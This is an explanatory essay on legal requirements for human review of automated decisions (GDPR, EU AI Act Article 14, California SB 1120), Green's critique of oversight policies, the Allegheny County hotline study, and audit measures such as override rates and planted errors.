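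The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has paid more attention to the reviewer's working conditions. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), which summarises the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), reviewers need access to the information behind a decision and must be able to override it without fear of repercussions. A target like the one naviHealth's former coordinators described would fail the second condition. A later EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high.

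Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. The design must also ensure that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that entry.

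Reviewers can know about a bias and still be swayed by it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that overseers can easily end up approving outputs without scrutiny, especially when a system is complex.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

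Under California's SB 1120, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would need good records to show that a doctor had signed refusals without reading the files, as plaintiffs allege happened at Cigna. The law probably offers little protection in cases like the nH Predict ones, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

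| Rule | What human review must involve | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Under regulators' guidance, a person who can change the decision and considers all relevant data | In force |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | In force, with detailed guidance still in draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
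| California SB 1120 | A qualified clinician who considers the individual patient before refusing care | In force since January 2025 |

### Green's objection and the evidence from Allegheny County

All four rules rest on the idea that a person with enough authority and information will correct a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require.

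Green also thinks such policies can do harm. A government agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, frontline staff get the blame, even though managers chose the tool and a vendor built it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Both the justification and the evidence would then need public review and approval.

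Defenders of human review can reply that people correct machines under the right conditions, and that removing reviewers would let more errors through. The best support comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which used a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as a natural experiment.

Hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving the workers a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that estimated the risk of events such as a child's removal from home. If the removal score for any child reached 18, the software marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

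The county later discovered that some inputs had been wrong, often because a database query returned zero instead of the true value, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They excluded cases in which workers had no discretion, which left 11,802 reports.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
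|---|---|
| Any case marked mandatory | 66% |
| Case wrongly marked mandatory | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | About 30% |

Workers investigated cases whose on-screen scores were too low about twice as often as other cases with scores in the same range. If they had followed the scores blindly, the two rates would have been similar. But they did take the tool into account. Among cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards.

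The extra investigations also seem to have been justified. Among investigated families in the 11–15 range, more than half of those with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others. But this outcome is known only for investigated families, so it can't show how many cases the workers wrongly closed.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected these scores only in the highest range, and even then investigated 57% of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score didn't cover.

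The workers may not have noticed that any scores were faulty. They had heard the call and could still see the correct records, so they could make a better decision by relying on those and giving the score less weight. The families benefit equally whether or not workers noticed the fault. But that benefit depends on reviewers having information that the fault hasn't affected. If the screen had shown only the score and the model's faulty inputs, workers would have had much less chance of correcting the score.

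De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the score existed. People who start the job with a score on the screen may never develop the same skill. The study could not separate the effects of experience, access to records and freedom to disagree, and most of the errors in the scores were small.

Even experienced reviewers with good information may do little about an error that affects a whole group, as happened with the care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness. A doctor could not have seen that bias from one patient's file, whereas the fault in Allegheny made some families' scores conflict with their records.

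Newer evidence suggests that many organisations don't give reviewers a real role. The UK regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The regulator concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many employers had described their tools as only supporting human decisions.

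This supports Green's concern that a human role on paper can make a system look safer than it is. It doesn't contradict the Allegheny result, because it concerns whether people review decisions, not how well they do it. The Allegheny study is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, but it covers one hotline with its own staff and records, so another agency can't rely on it without testing its own reviewers.

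### What an auditor can measure

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports the UK regulator's early view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. An auditor can look for evidence of that assessment in how often reviewers override the system, how long they spend on each case and what share of planted errors they catch.

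The **override rate** is the easiest measure to calculate and probably also the easiest to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A careful reviewer overrides those 20, which gives an override rate of 2%. A careless reviewer who has heard that auditors dislike low rates gets the same rate by overriding 20 at random, which on average corrects 0.4 errors and rejects 19.6 good recommendations.

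A more useful measure compares override rates for correct and incorrect outputs. In Allegheny County, workers closed without an investigation 34% of all cases marked mandatory, but 43% of those wrongly marked. They were therefore more likely to override a marking when it was wrong. Most organisations can't make this comparison from ordinary records, because they don't know which outputs were wrong.

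**Time per case** can help an auditor find reviewers who sign without reading, but the auditor needs the time for every case because an average can hide them. If a loan file takes at least four minutes to read, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on half the files and 7 minutes 40 seconds on the rest still averages four minutes.

A long review is weak evidence that the reviewer exercised independent judgment. The reviewer may have left the file open during a phone call, or spent ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the score. A short review can be enough for some cases, such as an application that lacks a required document.

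Planted errors test detection directly because the auditor knows the right answer, but they take time to produce a reliable figure. If a reviewer handles 200 cases a week and 1% are planted, it takes 25 weeks to collect 50. A reviewer who catches 45 of those has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. An auditor might change an applicant's income from 30,000 euros to 300,000, whereas a real error may be an outdated address or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Auditors can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and probably nobody would have thought of a health score that predicted the wrong outcome.

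A reviewer who catches every planted error may still not be free to act on real ones. An auditor should therefore follow a sample of overrides to see whether they took effect, and check whether managers penalise staff who override often. DLA Piper notes that the EDPS checklist covers logs, performance indicators and operators' authority to override a system.

These figures describe a reviewer's work across many cases, but Article 22 protects each person individually. A bank whose analysts catch 95% of planted errors may still have refused a particular applicant without anyone opening the file. To answer that applicant, the bank needs a record, made before the refusal took effect, of who reviewed the application, what they looked at and why they agreed with the score. Reviewers can fill in this record by copying a standard sentence, so an auditor should also check some of the reasons against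 the files.
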